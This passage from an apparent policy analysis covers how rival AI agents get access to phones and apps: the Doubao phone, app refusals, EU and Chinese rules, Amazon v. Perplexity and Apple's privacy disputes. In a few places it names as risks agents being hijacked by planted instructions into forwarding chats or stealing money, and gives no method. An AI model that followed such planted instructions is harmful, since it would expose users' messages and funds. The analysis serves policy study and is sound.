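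A rule that required every agent, including Gemini, to pass the same published security test would be much easier to defend on all five lines of argument, because it would address a real risk, restrict less than a ban, and treat Google's own product like everyone else's. Google would have to offer the test free in the EU. It would also give up Gemini's advantage in countries where no law requires it to do so.

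That is why both companies may prefer different rules for different places. Apple already varies its rules by region for app stores, the side button and Siri AI. Software can check where a phone is and switch features on accordingly. Developers of rival agents would bear most of the burden, because they would have to build one product for Germany that can operate apps, another for Japan that users can summon quickly but that can't operate apps, and a third for the US that is little more than a chatbot.

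Regional rules also produce evidence that lawyers elsewhere can use. Epic lost to Apple because it could not show that a less restrictive system would keep iPhones safe. If certified assistants operate Android apps in Europe from 2027 without a rise in theft or leaked messages, the next American plaintiff will be able to cite a working example. But Apple and Google will have a stronger argument for restricting agents elsewhere if hijacked agents steal money from European users' bank accounts.

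## May an app refuse an agent that the user and the phone have approved?

A supermarket can object to an agent using its app even if the phone and the user allow it. The supermarket runs the servers that take the order, and it can log customers out if it suspects that software is operating the app. Opening the operating system to agents therefore doesn't stop the owners of popular apps from blocking them. China has the most experience with this conflict, because a phone with a powerful agent went on sale there before anyone had settled which apps the agent could use.

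### The Doubao phone

In December 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153 with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* explains that Doubao held INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that manufacturers usually reserve for their own system components, and could therefore read the screen and imitate touches in other companies' apps. An industry expert told Yicai that the assistant was set up "as if it were part of the operating system". ByteDance got this access through its deal with ZTE and did not need an agreement with each app.

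The apps reacted within days. WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, closed unexpectedly when the assistant ran it. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reports that Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, its second-hand marketplace Idle Fish and its ticket app Damai refused logins from the phone. Banking apps also blocked the assistant, and Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) reports that the payment app Alipay did too. Tencent denied taking targeted action. According to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026), a WeChat representative said the phone might have set off existing security controls. This is plausible, because software that detects fraudulent bots looks for simulated input like Doubao's.

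Doubao's team replied on the social network Weibo that the product involved no malicious hacking, but acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS was a system-level permission. ByteDance then withdrew some functions. It said in a statement, which Tech Edition (2025) dates to 6 December, that it would stop the phone from collecting rewards that apps offer to human users. 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) reports that ByteDance also restricted the agent in financial apps and competitive games. The limits on rewards and competitive games were the easiest to justify, because an agent that collects rewards all night costs the app's owner money and one that plays ranked games cheats the other players.

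### 155 refusals

ByteDance returned with a consumer version on 14 September 2026, and the first phone to carry it, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later. This time ByteDance published a rule for other companies' apps, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). A developer can refuse all automation, or refuse only screenshots, simulated input or changes to content (罗, 2026, *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*). The developer can also set different limits for different pages and purposes.

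For the first 30 days, Doubao operated only in apps whose developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance treated developers who had not responded as having consented, although it said it would give Doubao access to their apps gradually, according to risk. Developers can still refuse later, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days.

The 30-day pause also applied to people who had bought the first phone. *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫, 2026) describes owners who had grown used to having the agent call taxis and order takeaways and suddenly had to do it by hand. 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* reports that during the pause Doubao could operate the phone's system apps, ZTE's apps, ByteDance's own apps and a few others whose developers had agreed in advance. The rule respected developers' wishes, but it also gave ByteDance's apps a month with very little competition on ByteDance's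 own phone.

On 14 October, ByteDance published the list of apps that had refused. The list had 151 or 153 apps in that day's reports and 155 in its final version. Of the 155, 66 are linked to Tencent, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to the video company Kuaishou and 11 to the delivery company Meituan. These four groups account for nearly three-quarters of the refusals. The rest include banks, the three largest telecom operators and the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi. Doubao can't operate any of these apps, though people can still open them themselves.

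An app's owner may still object to an agent that respects the app's refusal. On 24 September, owners of the NaviX Ultra reported that Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* had warned them about their device and logged them out. ByteDance said the next day that its assistant had not performed any operations on Tencent's game systems. Nobody has confirmed the cause. If ByteDance is right, Tencent's controls reacted to the phone itself and logged people out because it contained an agent they weren't using.

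### What China's regulator decided

China's industry ministry published a notice on 6 November 2026 about phones, tablets and wearables that come with an agent installed. These devices already needed a permit to connect to the telecom network, and the ministry made the agent part of that approval. According to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), the manufacturer's main duties are to have the agent's compatibility with the device tested, to have the risk of fraud assessed, and to report major changes to the device and have it tested again. Agents should also carry a unique identity code based on national standards.

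The notice also directs app stores to have developers state, with an electronic signature, whether they agree to let agents call their apps. Without a declaration of consent, an agent may not force access to an app, according to a People's Daily Online article reproduced in 东方财富网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026). SAEP has the opposite rule for app owners who don't respond, so Doubao will eventually enter the app of a small shop that has never heard of the protocol. ByteDance would have to change this default if "calling" an app includes tapping through its screens. That is the natural reading, since Doubao used screen automation to enter apps without permission.

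The identity codes could let an app admit careful agents while refusing careless ones, and trace a disputed order to the software that placed it. On Android 17, however, Google's AppFunctions no longer identifies the calling agent to the app.

The ministry also wants to supervise updates. Manufacturers must submit a plan before they upgrade agents on phones already in use, and experts assess the upgrade before its general release. How much this covers depends on whether the ministry also counts a change of model on the company's server as an upgrade. App review can miss such a change.

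These rules will affect many more companies than ByteDance and ZTE. By 30 September, Honor's Magic9 series and the STEPX Neo, a phone built around its maker's own AI model, had also received network permits, according to 李 (2026) in *豆包手机之后，多款智能体手机密集入网*. ZTE is reportedly open to working with other AI developers. Each of these agents will need access to WeChat, Taobao and Meituan to do the errands people care about most.

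### What the two sides want

ByteDance's list gives no reasons for the refusals, but the kinds of app suggest several. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, points to payments, refunds and responsibility for mistakes in shopping apps, identity checks in banking apps, and cheating in games. If an agent orders 12 cartons of milk instead of two, the supermarket has to deal with the refund, even though it did not choose the software that made the mistake. Similarly, a bank must decide whether a customer or a hijacked agent sent a payment.

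Messaging apps have a further reason to refuse an agent. The phone's owner can consent for themselves, but the friend who wrote to them hasn't agreed to let ByteDance's model read the message.

App owners also have money at stake. A supermarket can charge brands for a place at the top of its search results because shoppers look there. If an agent goes straight to the cheapest milk, that place is worth less. The supermarket also learns less about its customers if they speak only to the agent, and the company behind the agent could later send the same order to a competitor. The supermarket bears these losses because the agent does its job well.

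Users want their errands done, and many benefit from an agent that doesn't favour the shop. Qu Ran, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, argued at a Fudan University seminar that consumers' right to choose covers comparing and sorting products as well as buying them, and that an app shouldn't deny people help with this just because the helper is an AI. *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reports broad agreement at the seminar that an agent is the user's tool for everyday errands, so an app should not demand "dual authorisation", meaning its own consent on top of the user's. The speakers accepted extra checks for payments and other sensitive tasks.

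Two lawyers at the seminar said that companies blocked agents mainly out of commercial interest, and that security and fraud prevention were often only the public explanation. The list gives them some support, because DeepSeek, Kimi, Tencent and Alibaba all offer their own chatbots, and an AI company has an obvious reason not to become a tool inside a competitor's assistant. But the article quotes no one from the companies that refused, and a bank's fear of fraud could be real even if there is also a motive to exclude Doubao. Chi Cheng, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, made the more useful proposal of weighing the benefit to users and asking whether a milder measure would work. For example, an agent could look up train times and fill in a booking but leave money transfers to the user.

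### Signal's objection

The strongest case for refusal rests on privacy rather than sales. Signal is a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, argued at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025 that agents threaten this protection. An agent that finds a concert, books tickets and tells the user's friends needs access to the browser, the payment card, the calendar and the messaging app. Whittaker compared the separation between apps and the operating system to a "blood-brain barrier" that such an agent would break.

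The phone decrypts a Signal message to display it, and an agent with access to the screen can then read it. If the agent's model runs in the cloud, the text may leave the phone for a server that Signal designed its app to keep messages away from. Signal can't prevent this by improving its encryption.

Signal has never guaranteed that a recipient would keep a secret, since any user can photograph a chat or show it to someone. But an agent could expose far more, because it might read every message in the background while looking for useful context, without anyone in the chat deciding to share anything in particular. Even a careful Signal user loses protection when a friend switches on an agent.

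ByteDance's answer is to isolate data and models from the software around them. Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), a translation of and commentary on the company's security white paper, describes doing this in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip, on the phone and in the cloud. This could stop a curious employee or an intruder on the server from reading messages, but it would not stop an agent from following a planted instruction to forward a chat, since the agent would be using access it legitimately had.

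An app can block some access by itself, as Signal began doing in May 2025 with Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so that people can search their past activity. Signal marked its window as copyright-protected video, so Windows showed a blank space in screenshots. Signal complained that Microsoft had given app developers no better way to refuse, and warned that the setting could interfere with screen readers for blind people. Unlike this workaround, a control built into the operating system could distinguish a screen reader from an agent.

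### Could an app in Europe choose only Gemini?

Two features of the European Commission's Android decision depend on apps' cooperation. The Commission says that structured actions cover only what "the apps and the user have chosen to make available to AI services", and the central store of app data is limited to what they "have chosen to share with other AI assistants". The supermarket can therefore keep its purchase histories out of the central store and offer agents no "add to basket" function.

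It is less clear whether the supermarket could offer that function to Gemini and deny it to ChatGPT. John Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *European Commission*, says he thinks the measures rule this out. In his example, if the workplace chat app Slack opened its content to Gemini, it would have to open it to every assistant.

The Commission's guide supports him less than he suggests. For stored data, it refers to a choice to share with *other* assistants, which implies that an app could share with Gemini alone. For structured actions, it treats AI services as a group, and its wording fits either reading. The guide is also only a summary, so it can't override the binding measures. But the law itself suggests that Slack has no such duty, because Article 6(7) binds the gatekeeper. It bars Google from reserving the connection for Gemini, but doesn't require Slack, which isn't a gatekeeper, to trust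 any assistant.

In practice, the answer may depend on Google's design. AppFunctions hides the caller's identity from the app, so Slack could choose which assistants to accept only if Android offered a setting for it. Google would then have to make sure the setting didn't favour Gemini, as it would if Gemini were on by default and developers had to add rival assistants themselves.

Screen automation is different because it doesn't need the app's cooperation. The Commission's guide mentions the user's consent and possible certification of the assistant, but doesn't mention giving the app a choice. If the app has none, an agent may tap through the screens of a supermarket app that withholds its structured actions, leaving the supermarket with less control than if it had cooperated. Google could probably still give apps an opt-out as a security measure, as long as it was strictly necessary and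 applied to Gemini too. Without an opt-out, the supermarket would have to detect the agent itself and block the customer's account, as Chinese apps did.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The question has reached US courts in a case about a shopping agent in a web browser. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can search Amazon, compare prices and place orders in the user's account. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation. It accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. In March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that Comet probably had its users' permission but not Amazon's.

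The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction in the summer of 2026 and sent the case back to the district court. 宁 reports that Liang Chenying, a police-college lecturer, explained the ruling at the Fudan seminar: the court reasoned that the user is the one accessing Amazon's servers and Comet is the user's tool. The court also read the act narrowly because it is a criminal law. On this view, a user's permission can be enough to keep an agent's visit from counting as hacking.

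The ruling concerned a temporary order, so Amazon can still try to prove its case. It protects Perplexity from one legal claim, but it doesn't require Amazon to serve Perplexity, keep an account open or stop blocking software it detects. An agent that taps on the user's own phone looks even more like the user's tool than Comet does. The comparison is weaker for an agent that logs in to the user's account from its company's servers, because the company makes the connection.

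The rules differ most in what happens when the app's owner hasn't answered or has refused.

| Rule | The owner hasn't answered | The owner has refused |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's SAEP, since 14 October 2026 | Doubao may gradually enter, depending on risk | Doubao stays out |
| China's November notice | The agent may not force access | The agent may not force access |
| EU Android decision, structured actions | The agent has no function to call | The agent has no function to call |
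| EU Android decision, screen automation | The user's consent allows it | The Commission's guide provides no veto |
| US anti-hacking law, on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning | The user's permission may be enough | The user's permission may still be enough, but the owner can try to block the agent |

### Whom would an opt-out favour?

Apple or Google could build a way for apps to refuse agents into the operating system. An app would declare which agents, screens or actions it wanted to exclude, and the phone would enforce this before the agent could see the screen or tap on it. That would work better than having every app detect bots itself, and people would be less likely to lose their accounts because a security system mistook them for bots.

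The protection would be most valuable for Signal's messages and a bank's login codes, where a single leak can do lasting harm. But a declaration on one phone can't protect a message on the recipient's phone unless that phone's system enforces it too. An agent could also visit the supermarket's website in a browser, where the app's declaration might not apply.

The benefits would go mainly to companies that can refuse agents without losing customers. Taobao can refuse Doubao because people will open Taobao anyway. A small supermarket that refused might lose the order to a competitor that an agent could use. Large app owners also have their own agents to promote. Alibaba's Qwen would gain if it were the only assistant that could shop on Taobao, and Amazon sells through its own shopping assistant while it fights Perplexity's. According to a lawyer at the Fudan seminar, the European Commission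 has already intervened against such an advantage in messaging, with an interim order that Meta let rival assistants back into WhatsApp after allowing only Meta AI.

How much the opt-out helped these companies would depend on its design. If apps could choose among agents, Google could pay the largest apps to admit only Gemini, shutting out rivals that had won access to Android. Requiring apps to admit or refuse all agents alike, including the phone's own, would prevent such deals, but it would also stop a bank from admitting one well-tested agent and excluding the rest. Letting apps refuse agents only on particular screens would harm competition less. Signal could hide its chats and a bank could hide its login codes, while the supermarket would find it harder to justify letting an agent see prices but not add items to the basket.

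## When does a safety rule also shut out rivals?

A ban on rival agents can keep criminals out of people's messages and also keep customers with Siri or Gemini. Competition lawyers call it foreclosure when a company with market power shuts rivals out or raises their costs. A safety rule can have this effect even if the engineers who wrote it thought only about safety. Apple and Google have reasons to be too strict with other companies' agents, and also some reasons to be too lax.

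### What the platform owner gains and loses

If an agent emptied someone's bank account, the victim might blame the phone as well as the agent. In its response to an EU review of the DMA, Apple (2025) said that people choose its products partly because it promises to protect their privacy and security. A platform owner that allowed dangerous agents could lose some such customers and might have to pay fines or compensation.

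Good agents from other companies also help sell phones, and a phone that couldn't run ChatGPT at all would be hard to sell. Apple (2021) told a US House committee that outside apps make the iPhone more desirable, and that it had developed fewer than 50 of the nearly two million apps in its store.

But both incentives are weaker because people rarely switch between iPhone and Android. Apple probably wouldn't lose many customers in a scandal over one unsafe agent.

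A rival's agent can also reduce income that a new game or weather app wouldn't affect. Scott Morton puts Google's payments to Apple for search at more than $20 billion a year. These payments are a share of the revenue from searches on Apple's devices, so Apple would earn less if iPhone owners asked ChatGPT instead of searching Google. Google would lose even more, because it keeps the larger part of that revenue.

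Commissions can make an app store's owner too lenient. Apple told the House committee that it took 30% of sales of digital content, falling to 15% for subscriptions after the first year, and nothing from advertising or physical goods. On those terms, Apple would earn money from a risky chatbot that sold subscriptions, but nothing when a careful agent ordered milk. Apple also sells ads in its store, and some of them led people to nudify apps.

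Sometimes the safer choice is also the more profitable one. Scott Morton explains that Apple sells powerful, expensive phones that can process personal data on the device, so its emphasis on privacy helps justify the price. The privacy protection is real even though Apple profits from it, so profit alone doesn't prove that a safety rule is a pretext.

*Does it Matter if Competition is Fair or on the Merits?*, a paper from the Technology Policy Institute, argues that when a platform owner favours its own product, this can strengthen or weaken competition and make it easier or harder for new companies to enter the market. For example, Gemini's privileges might help Google compete with ChatGPT, which has many users. They are more worrying if they prevent every other agent from doing the same tasks.

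### A simple model of the decision

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Suppose an agent is unsafe with probability *p*. If it is safe, it brings a benefit *B* to everyone affected, and if it is unsafe, it does harm *H*. On average, admitting the agent is worth (1 − p)B − pH, so society should admit it when:

p < B / (B + H)

If B is 10 and H is 90, society should accept a risk of up to 10%.

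The platform owner sees only part of this. It captures a share *b* of the benefit, for example through phone sales and commissions, and bears a share *h* of the harm. If the agent is safe and competes with the owner's own, the owner also loses profit *L*. It therefore admits the agent when:

p < (bB − L) / (bB − L + hH)

This formula works as long as bB is larger than L. If L is larger, the owner loses money even on a perfectly safe rival, so it rejects every rival.

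| Situation | b | h | L | Highest risk the owner accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't compete with the owner's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10% |
| The agent threatens the owner's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | About 2% |
| The owner bears little of the harm | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | About 36% |
| The agent is a threat, and the owner bears little of the harm | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 10% |
| The agent is the owner's own and earns it an extra 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | About 17% |

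Suppose a rival agent has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and that it would bring society a benefit of 10 if safe and a harm of 90 if unsafe. Admitting it has an expected value to society of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. A platform owner that would lose 4 to the rival expects to end up 1.3 worse off, so it rejects the agent, even though it would release its own agent with three times the risk.

An owner that bears little of the harm makes the opposite mistake. It would admit an agent with a 20% chance of being unsafe, even though doing so causes an average loss to society of 10. Real owners may well bear little of the harm, because most of the loss from a hijacked agent falls on the user, the bank or the user's contacts.

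In the fourth row, the two biases cancel out and the owner accepts exactly the risk that society should. If a government removed the owner's reason to fear rivals but left h at 0.1, the owner's limit would rise from 10% to 36%. A law that opens phones to competing agents therefore works better if someone is also held responsible for the harm those agents do.

The model's largest omission is uncertainty about *p*, which nobody knows. A few test orders aren't enough to estimate it, and an owner that would rather keep a rival out has little reason to pay for better tests. The model also treats each decision as yes or no, but an operating system can admit an agent and require approval for its payments, which reduces H while keeping most of B.

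Rejecting a rival also doesn't remove the risk, though the model assumes it does. People who can't use ChatGPT for an errand may use Gemini, which attackers can hijack too. An owner should therefore compare a rival's risk with that of the agent people would use instead. The model also leaves out effects over time. If Apple keeps an agent out this year, the agent's developer earns less and learns less from users, so the agent may be a weaker competitor next year even if Apple then lets it in.

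### The parental-control apps

In 2018, Apple announced Screen Time, a free iPhone feature that lets people limit how long they or their children use their phones. Over the following year, Apple removed or restricted 11 of the 17 most downloaded apps that offered parents similar controls, according to an analysis by The New York Times and the data firm Sensor Tower (reported in Kidscreen's *Apple cracks down on parental control apps*, 2019).

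Apple objected to the apps' use of mobile device management (MDM), a technology that lets employers control the phones they give to staff. In *The facts about parental control apps* (2019), Apple said that MDM could show a developer a child's location, app use, email accounts and browsing history, and that hackers could exploit it. Apple had begun looking into such uses in early 2017 and tightened its guidelines in the middle of that year, before it announced Screen Time. It said it gave developers 30 days to fix their apps, and insisted that "this isn't a matter of competition. It's a matter of security."

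Investigators for the U.S. House of Representatives later obtained internal emails and complaints from developers. Staff of the Democratic majority noted in their report that Apple had sold the apps for years and approved hundreds of updates to them. Developers complained that other apps that used MDM stayed in the store. One developer had spent more than $200,000 on an app and another $30,000 on the fix that Apple wanted, then heard that Apple would no longer support parental-control apps at all.

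Apple reversed its position in June 2019. According to the House report, it reinstated many of the apps on the day news broke of a Justice Department investigation into the company. The apps could use MDM again if their developers promised not to sell or disclose children's data. One developer told Apple that "really nothing much" had changed technically.

This reversal is the strongest evidence against the original ban. A promise doesn't reduce what an app can see, so if MDM was too dangerous in April, it was still too dangerous in June. Apple could have asked for a promise before removing any apps if that was enough, as the House report concludes. The report calls the episode a clear example of using privacy "as a sword to exclude rivals".

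The emails are weaker evidence of why Apple acted. When Apple's head of marketing communications read the Times article, he wrote, "This is quite incriminating. Is it true?" His question suggests that he didn't know, so it is little evidence of other people's motives at Apple. The communications team asked Tim Cook to approve a "narrative" about protecting children's privacy, but a press office would do that whether or not the narrative was true. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, gave more direct testimony when he told the investigators that senior executives looked for pretexts to remove apps that competed with Apple's services.

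Russia's competition authority examined the same conduct after a complaint from the security company Kaspersky Lab, which made a parental-control app. FAS Russia (2021) fined Apple about $12 million for giving its own products an advantage. It also objected that Apple's terms let Apple reject an app for any reason, even if the app met every requirement. Retail Insight Network reports that Apple appealed several times without success.

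The danger was real, but the ban was stricter than it needed to be. The same could happen with AI agents, which need at least as much access as MDM gives.

### App Tracking Transparency

Free apps often earn money from advertising, which pays better if the advertiser knows what a person has done in other companies' apps. Each iPhone has an advertising identifier that makes this tracking possible. Since April 2021, Apple has withheld the identifier from an app until the user agrees to tracking in a prompt that Apple mostly writes. Apple calls the system App Tracking Transparency (ATT).

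France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million over ATT in March 2025. Its *Targeted advertising* accepts the aim of protecting privacy but objects to the design. Consent through Apple's prompt didn't satisfy French data protection law, so apps had to show a second prompt of their own. Users therefore had to agree twice to allow tracking but could refuse it once. Apple used a single prompt for its own personalised advertising, and before iOS 15 it hadn't asked for consent at all.

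The French authority also asked the country's data protection regulator, CNIL, whether fixing this would weaken privacy. CNIL answered that a "marginal improvement" to the prompt would keep the protection and remove the duplication. Its opinion carries weight because its job is to protect personal data, and it had fined Apple for not asking users' consent. In December, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple €98.6 million after similarly finding that Apple could have offered the same protection by letting developers obtain consent in one step.

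Apple's App Tracking Transparency rule can have the same wording for everyone and still restrict only other companies. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), explained in its preliminary assessment that Apple defines "tracking" as combining data across companies. Apple combines data from its own store, accounts and devices, which isn't tracking under that definition. Apple may therefore be right in a narrow sense when it says, in reply to a £2 billion claim in London, that it is "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*).

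The German investigation also examined the prompts. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) describes a warning hand and the word "tracking" in the prompt for other companies' apps, while Apple's own prompt referred to "personalised advertising". Other developers had one or two sentences to explain why they wanted the data. In August 2026, Apple agreed to remove the hand and the word "tracking", make the two prompts more similar and give developers up to 4,000 characters for their explanation. An independent trustee will monitor the changes for seven years.

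Apple accepted these terms without admitting a breach, and the German authority closed the case without finding one. According to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*, Apple said that German data protection authorities shared its view that the existing prompt was clear and effective. PPC Land reports that those authorities welcomed ATT but didn't consider it necessary under data protection law. The French and Italian findings may not be final. *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency* lists the French case as still under appeal in April 2026. Apple said it would appeal the Italian decision, according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025).

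ATT also gave Apple a possible commercial motive. Apple generally earns nothing from other companies' advertising but often takes a commission when people pay for apps, so it could gain if ATT made advertising less profitable and more developers started charging. A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, cited by PPC Land, compared apps in Apple's and Google's stores and found that ATT raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points. That makes a large gain from upfront prices unlikely, but it doesn't show what Apple expected in 2021 or how much its own advertising business gained.

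The case matters for agents because it shows how much a platform owner can do without banning anything. Apple let every developer ask users for permission to track them, but it controlled the wording, the symbol and the number of times users had to agree. A platform owner could similarly allow every rival agent on its phones and still steer people away from them with a frightening prompt that its own agent never triggers.

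### How to tell protection from pretext

Outsiders can rarely determine why a company adopted a rule, and the people who adopted it may have had different reasons. It is more practical to check whether the rule does what a protective rule would do.

One sign that a rule is meant to protect users is that it also applies to the owner's product. In the model, an owner that fears a rival requires the rival's agent to keep its risk below 2% but accepts 17% from its own. A common limit would remove this difference. Apple's Trusted System Agent would likewise be more convincing as a safeguard if Siri had to use it. But ATT shows why a rule's effect matters as well as its wording. Suppose Apple ruled that no agent may send the contents of the screen to any company except the phone's maker. The rule would formally apply to Siri too, but it would stop only Siri's competitors.

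A protective rule should also address a stated threat, described in enough detail for someone else to test it. An engineer can check the claim that "MDM reveals a child's location", but not the claim that "third-party agents are unsafe", because it doesn't identify what an attacker would do or which agents are vulnerable. A stated threat isn't enough by itself, though, since Apple named one in both cases.

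The most revealing question in both cases was whether a less restrictive rule would have worked. Apple adopted a milder rule for parental-control apps, and CNIL described one for ATT. For a grocery agent, the milder rule might be a security test or a confirmation before payment. But a milder rule still has to work, and nobody has shown that Apple's promise-based fix for MDM protected children as well as the ban did.

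Publishing refusals would let outsiders check whether the owner applies its rule consistently. If Apple listed the agents it rejected, the rule each had broken and the evidence, a developer could see whether Apple had approved a similar agent. The makers of parental-control apps and blocked coding apps had no such list. Apple might have to withhold the details of an attack until developers had fixed the weakness, but it could still publish the decision and the general reason.

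The table shows how these signs apply to the two cases and to Android's rule that only a preinstalled assistant may use screen automation. Google can still enforce that rule outside the EU.

| Sign of protection | Parental-control apps | App Tracking Transparency | Android screen automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's product faces the same rule | No. Screen Time used functions that rivals asked for and didn't have | In wording, but not in effect | No. Google has reserved the tool for its own services |
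| The owner states a testable threat | Yes. MDM exposes children's data | Yes. Companies combine data about a user | Yes. Attackers can hijack an agent that controls apps |
| No milder option would do | No. Apple later adopted one | No, according to CNIL | Doubtful. The EU decision allows certification instead |
| The owner publishes refusals | No | Doesn't apply, because users decide | No. Rivals can't apply |

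Timing can add to the evidence but is easy to misread. Apple's removal of the parental-control apps looks suspicious because it came after the company announced Screen Time, but Apple had tightened the guideline a year earlier. A company also learns about the dangers of similar products while building its own. The date of the reinstatement is harder to explain on safety grounds, because a Justice Department investigation has no bearing on how safe MDM is.

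A rule can fail one of these checks and still be justified. Google might have a good reason to treat its own agent differently if, for example, it can inspect that agent's server but not a rival's. But then it should be able to name the difference and offer rivals a way to close it, such as an outside inspection. Scott Morton goes further and argues that the combination of three facts "effectively demolishes" Apple's privacy argument: Apple can set standards for other companies, users themselves ask for agents that read their email, and Apple already uses Google's technology in Siri.

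Her argument works against a complete ban, because a standard could admit careful companies, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss privacy concerns. People who ask for help with their email haven't agreed to the risk that strangers could hijack the agent. Apple also says it discards personal data after Google's model has processed it, which a rival assistant running on its developer's own servers might not do.

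### Could openness give too much power to AI companies?

Stopping Apple and Google from shutting out rivals may not spread power very widely. In its 2025 response, Apple accused the European Commission of serving "a handful of large, already successful, developers" that want to collect more data about iPhone users. For example, it said the Commission had forced it to let other companies collect the full content of people's notifications, which Apple itself can't access. Apple has an interest in making this argument, but the companies best placed to use deep access to phones are large. Scott Morton names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI among Gemini's competitors.

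She hopes that access will also attract new European companies, since the Android decision gives them a way to reach customers. It might, but they would start far behind. She cites the Draghi report, a 2024 study of the EU's competitiveness, which found that US companies received 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups and EU companies 6%. In the first years, Europeans who leave Gemini are more likely to move to ChatGPT than to a European start-up.

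A popular agent would have power over other businesses as well as its users. If millions of people told ChatGPT to "order my usual groceries", OpenAI could influence which supermarket received the orders, and might charge supermarkets for them. Supermarkets that no longer depended on Apple and Google could then depend on OpenAI. Scott Morton fears the market will tip towards Google, and it could also tip towards ChatGPT if ChatGPT were already ahead when phones opened to rival agents.

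This power may be easier to challenge than Apple's or Google's. Installing another assistant takes minutes and costs little, while changing phones is expensive and means moving everything across. The Android decision will also let several assistants listen for their own wake words, so people won't be limited to one. But an agent that has learned someone's diet, budget and family birthdays over several years may be almost as hard to leave as a phone, unless its user can take that information along.

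Keeping phones closed wouldn't necessarily help small companies either. The French authority found that ATT hurt small publishers most, because companies such as Meta and Google have plenty of their own data and depend less on tracking. Safety tests for agents could have a similar effect. A hypothetical €200,000 certificate would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could put the small grocery company out of business.

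As a partial remedy, Apple has proposed barring gatekeepers from using the DMA's access rights. This would address a real imbalance by keeping Google and Meta from using the law to demand deeper access to iPhones. But it wouldn't apply to an AI company that the Commission hasn't designated as a gatekeeper, however popular its agent became. It would also let Apple keep giving Google's and Meta's assistants less access to the iPhone than Siri has.

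The risk that a few AI companies will become powerful is a reason to attach conditions to access, such as limiting what an agent's provider may do with the data and requiring it to tell users when a shop has paid for a recommendation. It is a weaker reason to refuse access altogether, because refusal would leave the same power over how people run errands with Apple and Google, which already control the phone.

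## Who other than the platform owner could decide which agents are safe?

Keeping unsafe agents off phones involves three jobs. Somebody has to write the standard, such as "an agent must resist 99 out of 100 planted instructions", and somebody has to judge whether a particular agent meets it. The phone then has to enforce that judgment by granting or refusing access to other apps. Apple and Google usually do all three jobs, although they compete with the companies whose agents they judge.

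Enforcement has to happen in the operating system. Android delivers an agent's taps, and iOS holds the index of a user's messages, so a laboratory's verdict has no effect until one of them acts on it. Apple is right that no other software can do this for every app at once. But the operating system doesn't need an opinion about the agent. It could check a certificate, a small file in which a certifier names the agent it has approved and adds a digital signature that others can't forge. For the grocery agent, this might work as follows:

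1. The agent asks Android for screen automation and presents its certificate.
2. Android checks that the signature comes from a certifier it accepts, that the certificate belongs to this agent and that it hasn't expired.
3. Android checks a list of certificates that certifiers have withdrawn.
4. If everything is in order, Android asks the user for consent and opens the session.

These steps don't depend on Google's opinion of the grocery company. That opinion could still matter if Google chose the certifiers, as it may under the EU's rules for Qualified AI assistants. Banks and web browsers have used similar certificates for years, but they differ in who chooses the certifiers.

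### Banks must admit companies they didn't choose

Since January 2018, an EU law known as PSD2 has required banks to open customers' accounts to other companies if the customer agrees. Under this arrangement, called open banking, a budgeting app can read the account and a payment company can send money from it. The banks are in much the same position as Google, because some of these companies compete with them and a dishonest one could seriously harm their customers.

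A national financial regulator, not the bank, decides which companies are fit to have access. It authorises or registers them, and they need insurance or a similar guarantee against claims. Each company then identifies itself to the bank with an electronic certificate. Bundesbank's *EBA publishes an Opinion on the use of eIDAS certificates under PSD2* explains that the bank chooses which kind of certificate to accept, because it provides the connection and has to keep it secure. Under PSD2, the bank can also block a company if it has objective evidence of fraud or unauthorised access, but it must report the incident to the regulator immediately.

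The law even allows something like screen automation. According to the European Court of Auditors (2025), which audits EU policies and spending, a bank can give outside companies access in two ways. It can build a dedicated interface, which resembles structured actions, or let them use the same web page as its customers. A company that uses the customers' page must clearly identify itself. Android 17, by contrast, hides an agent's identity from an app when the agent calls one of the app's functions.

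Banks had to accept licensed companies, but they could still make the connection unpleasant to use. The auditors list repeated identity checks, extra registrations and forms that made customers type in their account numbers. In June 2020, the EU's banking regulator, the EBA, said such practices broke the law, and later called on national authorities to have them removed.

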